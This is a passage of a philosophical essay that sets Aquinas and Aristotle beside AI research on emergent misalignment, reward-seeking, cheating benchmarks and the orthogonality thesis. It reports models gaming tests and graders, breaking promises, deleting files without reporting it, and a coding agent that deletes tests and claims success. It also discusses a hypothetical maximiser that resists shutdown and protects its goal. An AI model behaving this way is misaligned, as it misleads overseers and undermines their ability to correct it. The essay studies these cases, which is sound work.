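Aquinas would probably not have expected a model that cheats on tests to start framing people. He holds that anyone who has one virtue of character has them all, because they all depend on prudence, but that a person can have one vice without the others. In I-II 73.1, *Whether all sins are connected with one another?*, he explains that everyone who acts virtuously intends to follow reason, so the virtues share an aim. But a sinner wants some particular good and doesn't intend to depart from reason, and the goods that tempt people are unconnected and sometimes opposed. Nobody can have every vice at once, because some vices have opposite aims, such as a miser's desire to keep his money and a spendthrift's desire to get rid of it.

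One objector in the Article argues that vice must spread anyway, because each sin drives out the opposite virtue and whoever lacks one virtue lacks them all. Aquinas partly agrees. If someone repeats a bad act until it becomes a habit, he loses the opposite virtue and, with it, prudence. His other virtues are then incomplete, because they need prudence too. But he keeps his inclinations to good acts, and while he has those, he does not have the opposite vices. On this account, the hospital bookkeeper who stole for eleven years no longer has courage or kindness in the full sense, but she has not necessarily become cowardly or cruel.

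Aquinas's account predicts that a model that has learned to cheat will have poorer judgment in general, but no new inclination to do harm. Framing a colleague goes beyond that prediction. Passing tests and expanding a trading programme are different goods, and nothing in the account explains why training a model to seek the first would make it more willing to do wrong for the second.

Studies of what happens inside the models strengthen the case against him. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect to internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to a type of character, and singles out one "toxic persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened individual features of this kind in well-behaved models and got misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%. By adjusting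 the features in misaligned models, they brought the rate back almost to normal. Misconduct of many sorts thus depended on something shared, which is what Aquinas says vices lack. Another objector in the same Article quotes Augustine's view that all sins grow from self-love, and these results look more like that. (Aquinas answers that self-love scatters a person's desires among many different goods.)

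Aquinas can reply that he denies only that whoever has one vice must have them all. He allows that one vice can lead to another. He devotes Question I-II 84 to *One Sin as a Cause of Another Sin*, and elsewhere he traces both fraud and violence to covetousness. A model that sometimes gives harmful answers has not acquired every vice. So 73.1 is compatible with a tendency for one vice to lead to others, although it gives no reason to expect this between vices that serve unrelated goods.

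Another defence is that the features may come from stories about villains. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. In fiction, a villain who lies is usually also cruel and hungry for power. A model that learns from such stories may treat one kind of wrongdoing as the mark of a character who commits the others. In that case, the experiments show how people write about vice rather than how vices occur in actual people, which was Aquinas's subject. This defence is incomplete, because writers partly base their villains on people they have known.

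The persona account also fits OpenAI's finding that a small amount of harmless retraining can reverse the misalignment. Aquinas thinks of a vice as a settled habit, which a person would not normally lose so quickly. And if a machine has no will, it has no vices in his sense, so its misalignment can't be a case of connected vices.

The results therefore do not refute 73.1, but they count against a practical conclusion someone might draw from it, that a narrow fault will stay narrow, at least in machines trained on human writing. The controls support Aquinas's claim in the same Article that a sin gets its kind from the good the sinner turns to. In several of these experiments, the same code or the same cheat had different effects depending on what it appeared to be for.

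### Can behaviour reveal an end?

Someone could object that no experiment of this kind reveals an end, because the same conduct can serve different ends. Until researchers moved the coin, the agent that ran to the coin's usual place looked just like one that was seeking the coin. Likewise, a model that aims to do what its developers want and a model that aims to score well behave the same way as long as the scoring rewards what the developers want.

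The classroom and permission controls partly answer the objection. They keep the conduct the same and change its apparent purpose, which shows that purpose affects what a model learns, but they do not show what purpose the trained model has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question by changing what a model believes will achieve an end and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. "Believes" here means roughly that the model acts as if the claim were true.

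The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, tested whether models seek the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only the preferences, not how AI systems behave, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

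Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in the run the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

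The researchers gave the two parties opposite preferences because of a problem in their first attempts. If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake. When the documents say that users want the opposite, this explanation no longer works. The researchers also checked the method on models deliberately trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

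In the promise task, the late snapshot shows both faults, because it follows the grader where its developers want honesty and breaks its word to do so. Højmark and colleagues also found signs of a wrong end without false means. As training went on, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader over users and developers in harmless matters of style that involve no deception, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

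Even without any documents, the late snapshot broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, but the rate fell to 9% when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The swindler kept his promises for three years for much the same reason. Someone who tested only the honest copy would have seen few broken promises.

The method covers mostly coding tasks, and the effect was stronger on some than on others. It also cannot show whether the grader's approval is the model's last end. Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Similarly, an auditor could prove that the bookkeeper was after money without learning whether she wanted it for her own comfort or for her brother's treatment.

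### Do more capable models cheat more?

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers twenty models, many of them recent, and reports the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tracker results of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

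These figures cover more than craftiness. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent did not pretend anything, but it did not report the deletion. A high rate may therefore reflect wrong ends, false means or both. The estimates are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both have a rate of 4.1%, but the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

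Some apparent cheating may be a misunderstanding. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had Astra play chess in what the prompt called an evaluation of its ability. Astra secretly used a chess program in all twenty attempts, winning nineteen games and drawing one. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, Astra did not use the program in any of five further attempts, and it lost. Astra may have misread the original instruction, since its developers trained it to use tools. But a model that aimed only to satisfy the grader would also stop using the program once the definition made clear what the grader was looking for, so the result fits either explanation.

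An explicit ban leaves less room for misunderstanding. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises. When the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 37.1% of their passes. When it listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under some warnings than without them.

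The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also looked at what models write before they cheat. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tested tried to cheat in hacking exercises. The models often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning, but some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Those cases are the best evidence in these tests that a system can register that its means are false. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI does not use "cheating" to imply an intention to deceive.

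AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. On Gray Swan's tracker, several of the strongest models cheat least, and newer models often cheat less than older ones. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic office tasks.

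Other evidence suggests that cheating can increase with capability. In the study of minor cheating, the habit spread further in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In Højmark's study, models followed the grader more as training continued. That study comes closest to isolating the effect of capability, because its snapshots had no safety training. The models on the tracker differ in both capability and how their developers trained them to behave, so their falling rates cannot show the effect of capability alone. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to training. The most likely explanation for these results is that training for capability can increase the tendency to cheat, and that developers of some of the strongest models have since trained much of it away, at least in situations like those in the tests.

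A low rate of cheating may not hold when circumstances change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems with no teammates' work on show, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. An agent that is honest only until it sees a teammate cheat successfully lacks the stability that a virtue requires.

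## The orthogonality thesis compared with Aristotle and Aquinas

Tests like these concern AI systems that companies have already built, whereas the orthogonality thesis is a claim about every mind that anyone could build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He thinks that an agent could have almost any final goal, whether it was very intelligent or not.

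A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Suppose a stationery company puts an AI in charge of its factory and gives it one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. At first the AI finds a cheaper supplier of wire. Later it takes over other factories and stops anyone from switching it off. In the end it turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. A superintelligence is a mind far better than any human at nearly everything, and this "paperclip maximiser" is the standard example of one with a worthless goal.

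Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but he points out that such a man could still be intelligent. He could be good at planning how to get what he prefers, for example by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

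### Possible, likely and easy

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot get much done. He therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to their own intelligence.

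The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, not about what is likely. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people who have shown that a dangerous AI is possible often go on to talk as if it were likely, or even as if intelligence and goals were statistically independent, so that learning how intelligent an agent is would tell us nothing about what it wants. In a poll asking readers what the thesis implied, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, but the confusion is understandable because many people read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated".

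Bostrom himself does not think all goals are equally likely. He says it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. Nearly all developers want their systems to have decent goals, which the post gives as a reason to expect the opposite bias. Both points could be true, and the outcome would then depend on how much harder decent goals are to build in.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that designing it involves no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. Someone could accept the weak form and still think that a paperclip maximiser would need a blind spot to keep it from noticing that its goal is pointless, and that the blind spot would make it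 worse at other things. The strong form concerns the whole range of possible designs, so it does not imply that every method of building AI suits every goal.

A developer deciding whether to be careful needs only a much weaker version of the orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a modest version, on which being very good at means-end reasoning does not guarantee that a system has any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

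### Why a mind could have almost any goal

Much of the case for the thesis follows from Bostrom's definition. If intelligence is skill at finding means, the same skill can serve different goals, just as a navigation app that finds the fastest way to a hospital can also find the fastest way to a casino. Some AI designs have this separation built in. They score possible outcomes with a utility function and search for the action with the best expected score. As Armstrong says, the thesis is trivially true of these designs, because a programmer can replace the utility function without changing the search. But people and neural networks do not have a separate utility function to replace.

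David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a mind could learn everything there is to know and still not acquire a new final goal. Bostrom accepts this as support for the orthogonality thesis but does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to outweigh them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires.

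Armstrong's main argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeker that would work with any reward but that no computer could run. He imagines asking this ideal planner to design a machine that could exist and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goals, the planner would fail, a human society with a million years and enormous resources would also fail, and neither training nor evolution could ever produce such a machine. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. His argument makes the denial look implausible but does not refute it, because someone who thinks that no efficient machine could have the goal will accept that the planner would fail. He admits that he has not proved the thesis for machines that people could build.

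He has a better argument about what he calls an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone could build one, they could connect it to an AI of ordinary ability whose goal is to maximise paperclips. The ordinary AI would ask the oracle which of its available actions leads to the most paperclips and then choose that one. Together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, even though the oracle doesn't have that goal. To resist this argument, a critic has to claim that nothing could predict so well without caring about the right things.

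Yudkowsky argues for the strong form by imagining aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, so he infers that an agent that wanted paperclips without being paid need not have any either. The example shows that a developed mind could turn its abilities to paperclips, but not that a mind could have developed those abilities if it had never cared about anything else. The people in the example learned to think as children, when they were curious and wanted to please their parents.

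### One sense of intelligence or two

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the thesis but object to its use in arguments that AI threatens human survival. The first premise of the standard argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, like ours but greater, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. In the second it means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal that someone else has set. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow.

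Müller and Cannon imagine a program that plays Go far better than any today. People who worry about AI suppose it could think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they do not suppose it could think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a program that can consider its power supply as well as the board should also be able to consider whether winning matters. An adult playing against a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

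Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could ask whether its goal is a good one, but argues that it would judge this by the goal it has while asking. The AI in the stationery factory would ask whether switching to another goal would lead to more paperclips. Switching usually would not, so the AI would keep its goal.

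Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will make and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser accepts because agreeing results in the most paperclips.

Häggström is right that being able to ask a question does not settle how one will answer it. But his reply assumes that the AI already has one fixed goal by which it judges everything, and he admits that this is partly circular. The assumption fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but will not rule it out, so he concludes only that this possibility lowers the risk from AI without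 removing it.

Some of these views are popular. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments motivate the people who make them. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, which argues against the thesis from moral realism, puts the probability of realism at about 85%.

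Dung argues that even the two views together would not make a superintelligence good. Philosophers have long discussed the amoralist, who might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but does not care about morality. Internalists accept that such people exist but deny that the professor sincerely judges that she ought to do something, because on their view a judgment that does not motivate her is not a real moral judgment. Likewise, an AI that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips would not have made a sincere moral judgment. Dung remarks that this "is not comforting", since the AI would still have killed everyone.

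The manager of the care home is an amoralist in her dealings with Mr Dunne. Aristotle's defenders gave the internalist's answer, that she merely recites the right words. Even if they are right, Mr Dunne still gets the pill, so Dung's argument succeeds against internalism as most philosophers hold it. Yudkowsky describes a rarer view, on which what is right must motivate every mind that understands it, and he accepts that this view contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Anyone who holds it must say that the maximiser does not understand what is right, however well it predicts what people will say about right and wrong.

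### Learning values together with skills

A different objection concerns how a mind becomes intelligent. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He suggests that this capacity may develop together with the ability to respond to evidence. If so, developers could not easily remove a highly intelligent system's ethical sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Dung reports that Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

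Railton gives a reason to think that a paperclip maximiser is unlikely, though he can accept that one is possible because he does not say that every superintelligence must be moral. Dung replies that an AI may understand morality perfectly and not care about it. This only partly answers Railton, because the capacity he describes includes responding appropriately to what is morally relevant as well as noticing it. If noticing and responding develop together, Dung needs evidence that an AI can do the first without the second.

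Dung finds some evidence for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning. Developers can train the same kind of system to maximise almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points because that scored better than playing the game properly. Dung admits that it is an open question whether every kind of reward could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. Systems that have learned only one game provide little evidence on that question.

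In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) goes further than Railton and argues that the thesis does not apply to language models at all. The models learned facts and values together from human writing, and both affect which words they are likely to choose next. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, Heylighen expects it to consider wire, machinery and perhaps new materials, and puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh at zero.

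Heylighen also argues that a mind without such values could not think effectively. A maximiser trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, floods, nesting birds and sunspots. It would also have to consider how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites brings back the rust. No computer could search through all the possibilities. Heylighen thinks that people and language models avoid this difficulty of picking out what is relevant, which philosophers call the frame problem, because many learned preferences direct their attention.

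This is a good objection to a machine that tries to find the best possible plan, but the orthogonality thesis requires only an agent that is very good at reaching its goal. Human factory managers make plenty of paperclips without listing every obstacle. The preferences that direct attention also need not be good. The swindler, for example, knew at once which teachers were lonely because their loneliness was useful to him.

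Heylighen's confidence about language models is also hard to reconcile with emergent misalignment, since the models that became misaligned had learned from human writing too. That writing may well give a model fairly decent values at first, but further training can change them.

### Aristotle, Aquinas and Bostrom on five questions

Neither Aristotle nor Aquinas considered whether a machine could want paperclips, but they did discuss most of what the thesis is about.

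| Question | Aristotle | Aquinas | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is skill at finding means neutral? | Yes: cleverness serves any target | Yes: natural resourcefulness serves good or evil | Yes: this skill is what he means by intelligence |
| Is practical wisdom neutral? | No: it needs a true view of the end, which only good people have | No: it needs right appetite | He does not discuss it, and leaves open what full rationality requires |
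| Can a mind have any final goal? | Everyone seeks happiness, but people disagree about what it is | Only one that it sees as good, though it may be mistaken | More or less any |
| Does greater intelligence correct a wrong goal? | No: good habits do | No: the demons have superb minds and never repent | Not in general: an agent usually has reason to keep its goal |
| Is a wrong goal an error? | Yes: wickedness deceives people about the end | Yes, in the false prudence of human beings; in the first angelic sin, a failure to consider the rule | He takes no position, but it need not be a failure of intelligence |

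Aristotle, Aquinas and Bostrom agree most closely about the skill of finding means. Aristotle would recognise the factory's AI as clever, if he allowed that a machine can act, and he would call its cleverness villainy because its target is bad. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is somewhat broader than cleverness, since it includes prediction for its own sake. Armstrong's oracle would be extremely intelligent in this sense but not clever in Aristotle's, because it only answers questions, and cleverness requires acting and succeeding.

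McCabe's reading of Aquinas weakens even this agreement, since he treats cunning as a degenerate form of practical reasoning. Railton's position is similar. The paperclip maximiser can partly make up for not caring about other things, because it has a reason to notice anything that might affect paperclip production. If it poisons a river, it will pay attention to the people downstream because they may shut the factory. But once they can no longer interfere, it has no reason to count their suffering against the plan.

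Aristotle and Aquinas both deny that a bad person can have practical wisdom. Bostrom can agree, because it is consistent to say that a wise machine would never turn people into paperclips and that a highly intelligent one might. Some disputes about whether "real" intelligence would be good are therefore about what the word means. Yudkowsky says that if an AI can build structures around stars to capture their energy, it does not matter for safety whether we call it "intelligent". Aristotle would have no reason to object, because he never says that villains are bad at getting what they want.

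The question is about more than words if wisdom brings abilities that a merely clever agent lacks. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may see that losing this battle is the way to win the war. But the general's insight is still about how to win, so a clever agent could have it. To show that wisdom adds abilities, they would need an example of someone who can do things because they care about the right end, and that a clever person with a bad end could not do even by imitating them. Aristotle offers no such example, because he thinks the clever person misses the right end itself.

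### Must a final goal look good?

Aquinas holds that nobody can will anything without seeing it as good in some way. How far this conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on what "good" means. If it only means "worth having", Aquinas's claim rules out almost no goals. A man can make lunch or chess his ultimate end, and saying that a paperclip maximiser sees paperclips as good would add nothing to saying that it pursues them.

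Aquinas thinks that a creature's nature limits what can attract it, and that people want other things as means to happiness or parts of it. A man who arranges his retirement around his meals expects them to make him happy, and he may discover that they do not. A paperclip maximiser has no wider desire that paperclips are supposed to satisfy, so it can have too few of them but cannot discover that they were not what it wanted.

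Häggström reports that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. A machine that changed its goal in this way would be very like a human being as Aquinas describes one. A retired man, for example, wants to be happy, and he wants lunch only as long as he thinks that happiness consists in it.

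Aquinas and Bostrom disagree about minds that have a will. Bostrom thinks such a mind could want paperclips and nothing else, while Aquinas thinks it would want them only as part of a happiness it cannot help seeking. Aristotle's view is closer to Aquinas's.

Aquinas and Bostrom need not disagree about machines. An archer can aim an arrow at anything, and if a machine has no will, as Tabaczek and Jagannathan believe, nothing in Aquinas rules out engineers directing it to make paperclips. Aquinas would deny that the machine had a last end, but it would still make paperclips. Bostrom also allows for this when he says that the thesis might be true because a system could be highly intelligent without having anything like beliefs or desires.

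### Would more intelligence correct the goal?

Neither Aristotle nor Aquinas expects greater intelligence to make an agent good, and the orthogonality thesis does not predict that it will. For Aristotle, greater cleverness would only make a burglar better at burglary, and for Aquinas, demons remain evil despite their intelligence.

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its goal from change, because it is more likely to achieve the goal in the future if it still has it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want anyone killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it. An agent has this reason to protect its goals whether they are good or bad.

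The paperclip maximiser's reason for keeping its goal also differs from Aquinas's explanation of why the demons never change theirs. The maximiser keeps its goal because doing so usually produces more paperclips, and it would give the goal up if a stronger AI offered enough paperclips in return. Lucifer would refuse any such bargain, because Aquinas holds that an angel never changes its mind once it has chosen.

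Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that human beings change their final goals. Häggström attributes this to our confusion about what we want. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. That is doubtful, because hunger strikers give up food for a cause. His claim that AI systems may differ from us in this respect is more plausible. Aquinas, by contrast with Häggström, holds that we can change our minds because our reason moves from one consideration to another.

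Current AI systems do not fit Bostrom's picture of a mind with one stable goal very well either. Their behaviour varies with the prompt, and developers can change it by further training. Heylighen argues that having many competing values makes a mind more adaptable, because each value keeps the others from being taken to extremes. A system with many values might well reconsider some of them in light of others, but it would not necessarily end up with better ones. For example, a system that cared about both honesty and pleasing its grader could settle a conflict between them by giving up honesty.

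### A mistake or a different preference?

Aristotle thinks a bad person is mistaken about how to live. In his account, practical syllogisms start from a claim about what is best. If a paperclip factory's AI started from "The best thing is to have as many paperclips as possible", he would say that this premise is false but that the rest of the AI's reasoning may be perfect.

Yudkowsky denies that the maximiser believes any such premise. It takes a person apart for materials because it has calculated that this leads to the most paperclips, not because it disagrees with us about the value of human life. Its calculation may be correct, and on this account it makes no mistake, because it makes no claim about what is best. Aristotle could reply that it then isn't engaged in practical reasoning at all, since practical reasoning aims at something as good. It would be more like the navigation app,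 which calculates a route to a casino without judging whether going there is good.

Häggström comes closer to saying that the machine is right. He considers the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, and says that it is false for the Go program, because for that program "negative utility" means winning fewer games. But then the program is using the same words to make a different claim, so it isn't rejecting ours, which may still be true. Häggström addresses this later by letting the words refer to something independent of the program's goal, such as total pleasure minus suffering. He grants that the program could then know that killing everyone would be bad in that sense, and asks why it should care.

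Bostrom's thesis is compatible with either description. He says that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a mind could be excellent at prediction and planning yet lack what it needs to understand them fully. Aquinas's demons are roughly like this. If Aristotle is right that the maximiser's goal is an error, that error would not make the machine any worse at predicting what people will do or at making wire.

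### Does classical Christianity reject the thesis?

In the talk *Playing God*, Redding (2024), the executive director of the Christian Transhumanist Association, argues that the Catholic and Orthodox traditions reject the orthogonality thesis. Redding quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who writes that the better a rational will knows the good for what it is, the more it will long for it. Redding concludes that "intelligence itself is alignment", so a truly intelligent being would want what is good.

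Redding sees that Satan is a problem for this view, since many Christians have pictured him as a brilliant rebel. He answers that Satan is something more like a beast, a virus or a parasite, not a superintelligence. In Dante's *Inferno*, for example, Satan is stuck in ice and gnaws on the dead. Redding also cites the biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who calls Satan a sub-personal force, and he describes this as a kind of consensus answer.

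Aquinas, a major figure in the Catholic tradition, doesn't share Redding's conclusion, since he believes in demons that are evil and far more intelligent than we are. Hart's sentence doesn't support that conclusion either, because Hart is writing about knowing the good for what it is, while Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning. Aquinas says that the demons lost the knowledge that produces love of God but kept their knowledge of the created world, so he could accept Hart's sentence and still believe that demons are very good at planning.

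Redding is right that, for Aquinas, minds do not have arbitrary goals, because every intellect naturally inclines towards the good in general. A Thomist should therefore reject the orthogonality thesis if it means that an intellect has no more natural connection with goodness than with paperclips. But as Bostrom states it, the thesis is that great intelligence can go with a bad final goal, and Aquinas gives an example of this.

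### Wisdom as a separate layer

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI systems need wisdom as well as intelligence. He treats intelligence as the ability to find the best way to reach a given goal, and wisdom as the ability to question whether anyone should pursue that goal at all. His example is a coding agent told to clean up a project's files. It deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The project looks tidier, but its engineers have lost their means of detecting broken code.

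Chang responds to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would already be wise, because it would look further ahead and consider everyone affected. He replies that the orthogonality thesis is true, and that it would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. This will not persuade anyone who rejects the thesis because they think intelligence does imply wisdom. Müller and Cannon, for instance, doubt that the thesis is true of general intelligence, and Chang would first have to answer them. Faults that have persisted as language models became more capable, such as flattering their users, are better evidence for his view.

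He uses "wisdom" to mean a layer of software above the part that plans, and he says explicitly that he is not writing about virtue or consciousness. Before the system acts, this layer has to make explicit how far ahead consequences count, whose interests count, and which losses would be irreversible. It refers hard cases to people. In the stationery factory, such a layer might stop a plan to demolish a village for its scrap metal, because the villagers' interests count and nobody could restore their homes.

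The layer needs a standard for these judgments. Häggström explains that if the maximiser asked itself whether making paperclips was worthwhile, it would answer by counting paperclips. Chang therefore has people supply the standard and revise it through what he calls legitimate governance. Aristotle would not call this practical wisdom, though it may be a sensible way to build a safer system. He requires the right rule to be present in the person who acts, whereas the layer follows a rule supplied by others, like the nurse who follows the manager's manual to the letter.

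Chang also says that wisdom can exist without continuous intelligence. His example is Odysseus, who had himself bound before he reached the Sirens because he knew that their song would overpower him. Aristotle holds that practical wisdom cannot exist without cleverness, so he would attribute the wisdom to Odysseus as the planner, not to the ropes. If Chang's layer works as he intends, wisdom in Aristotle's sense belongs to the people who set its limits.
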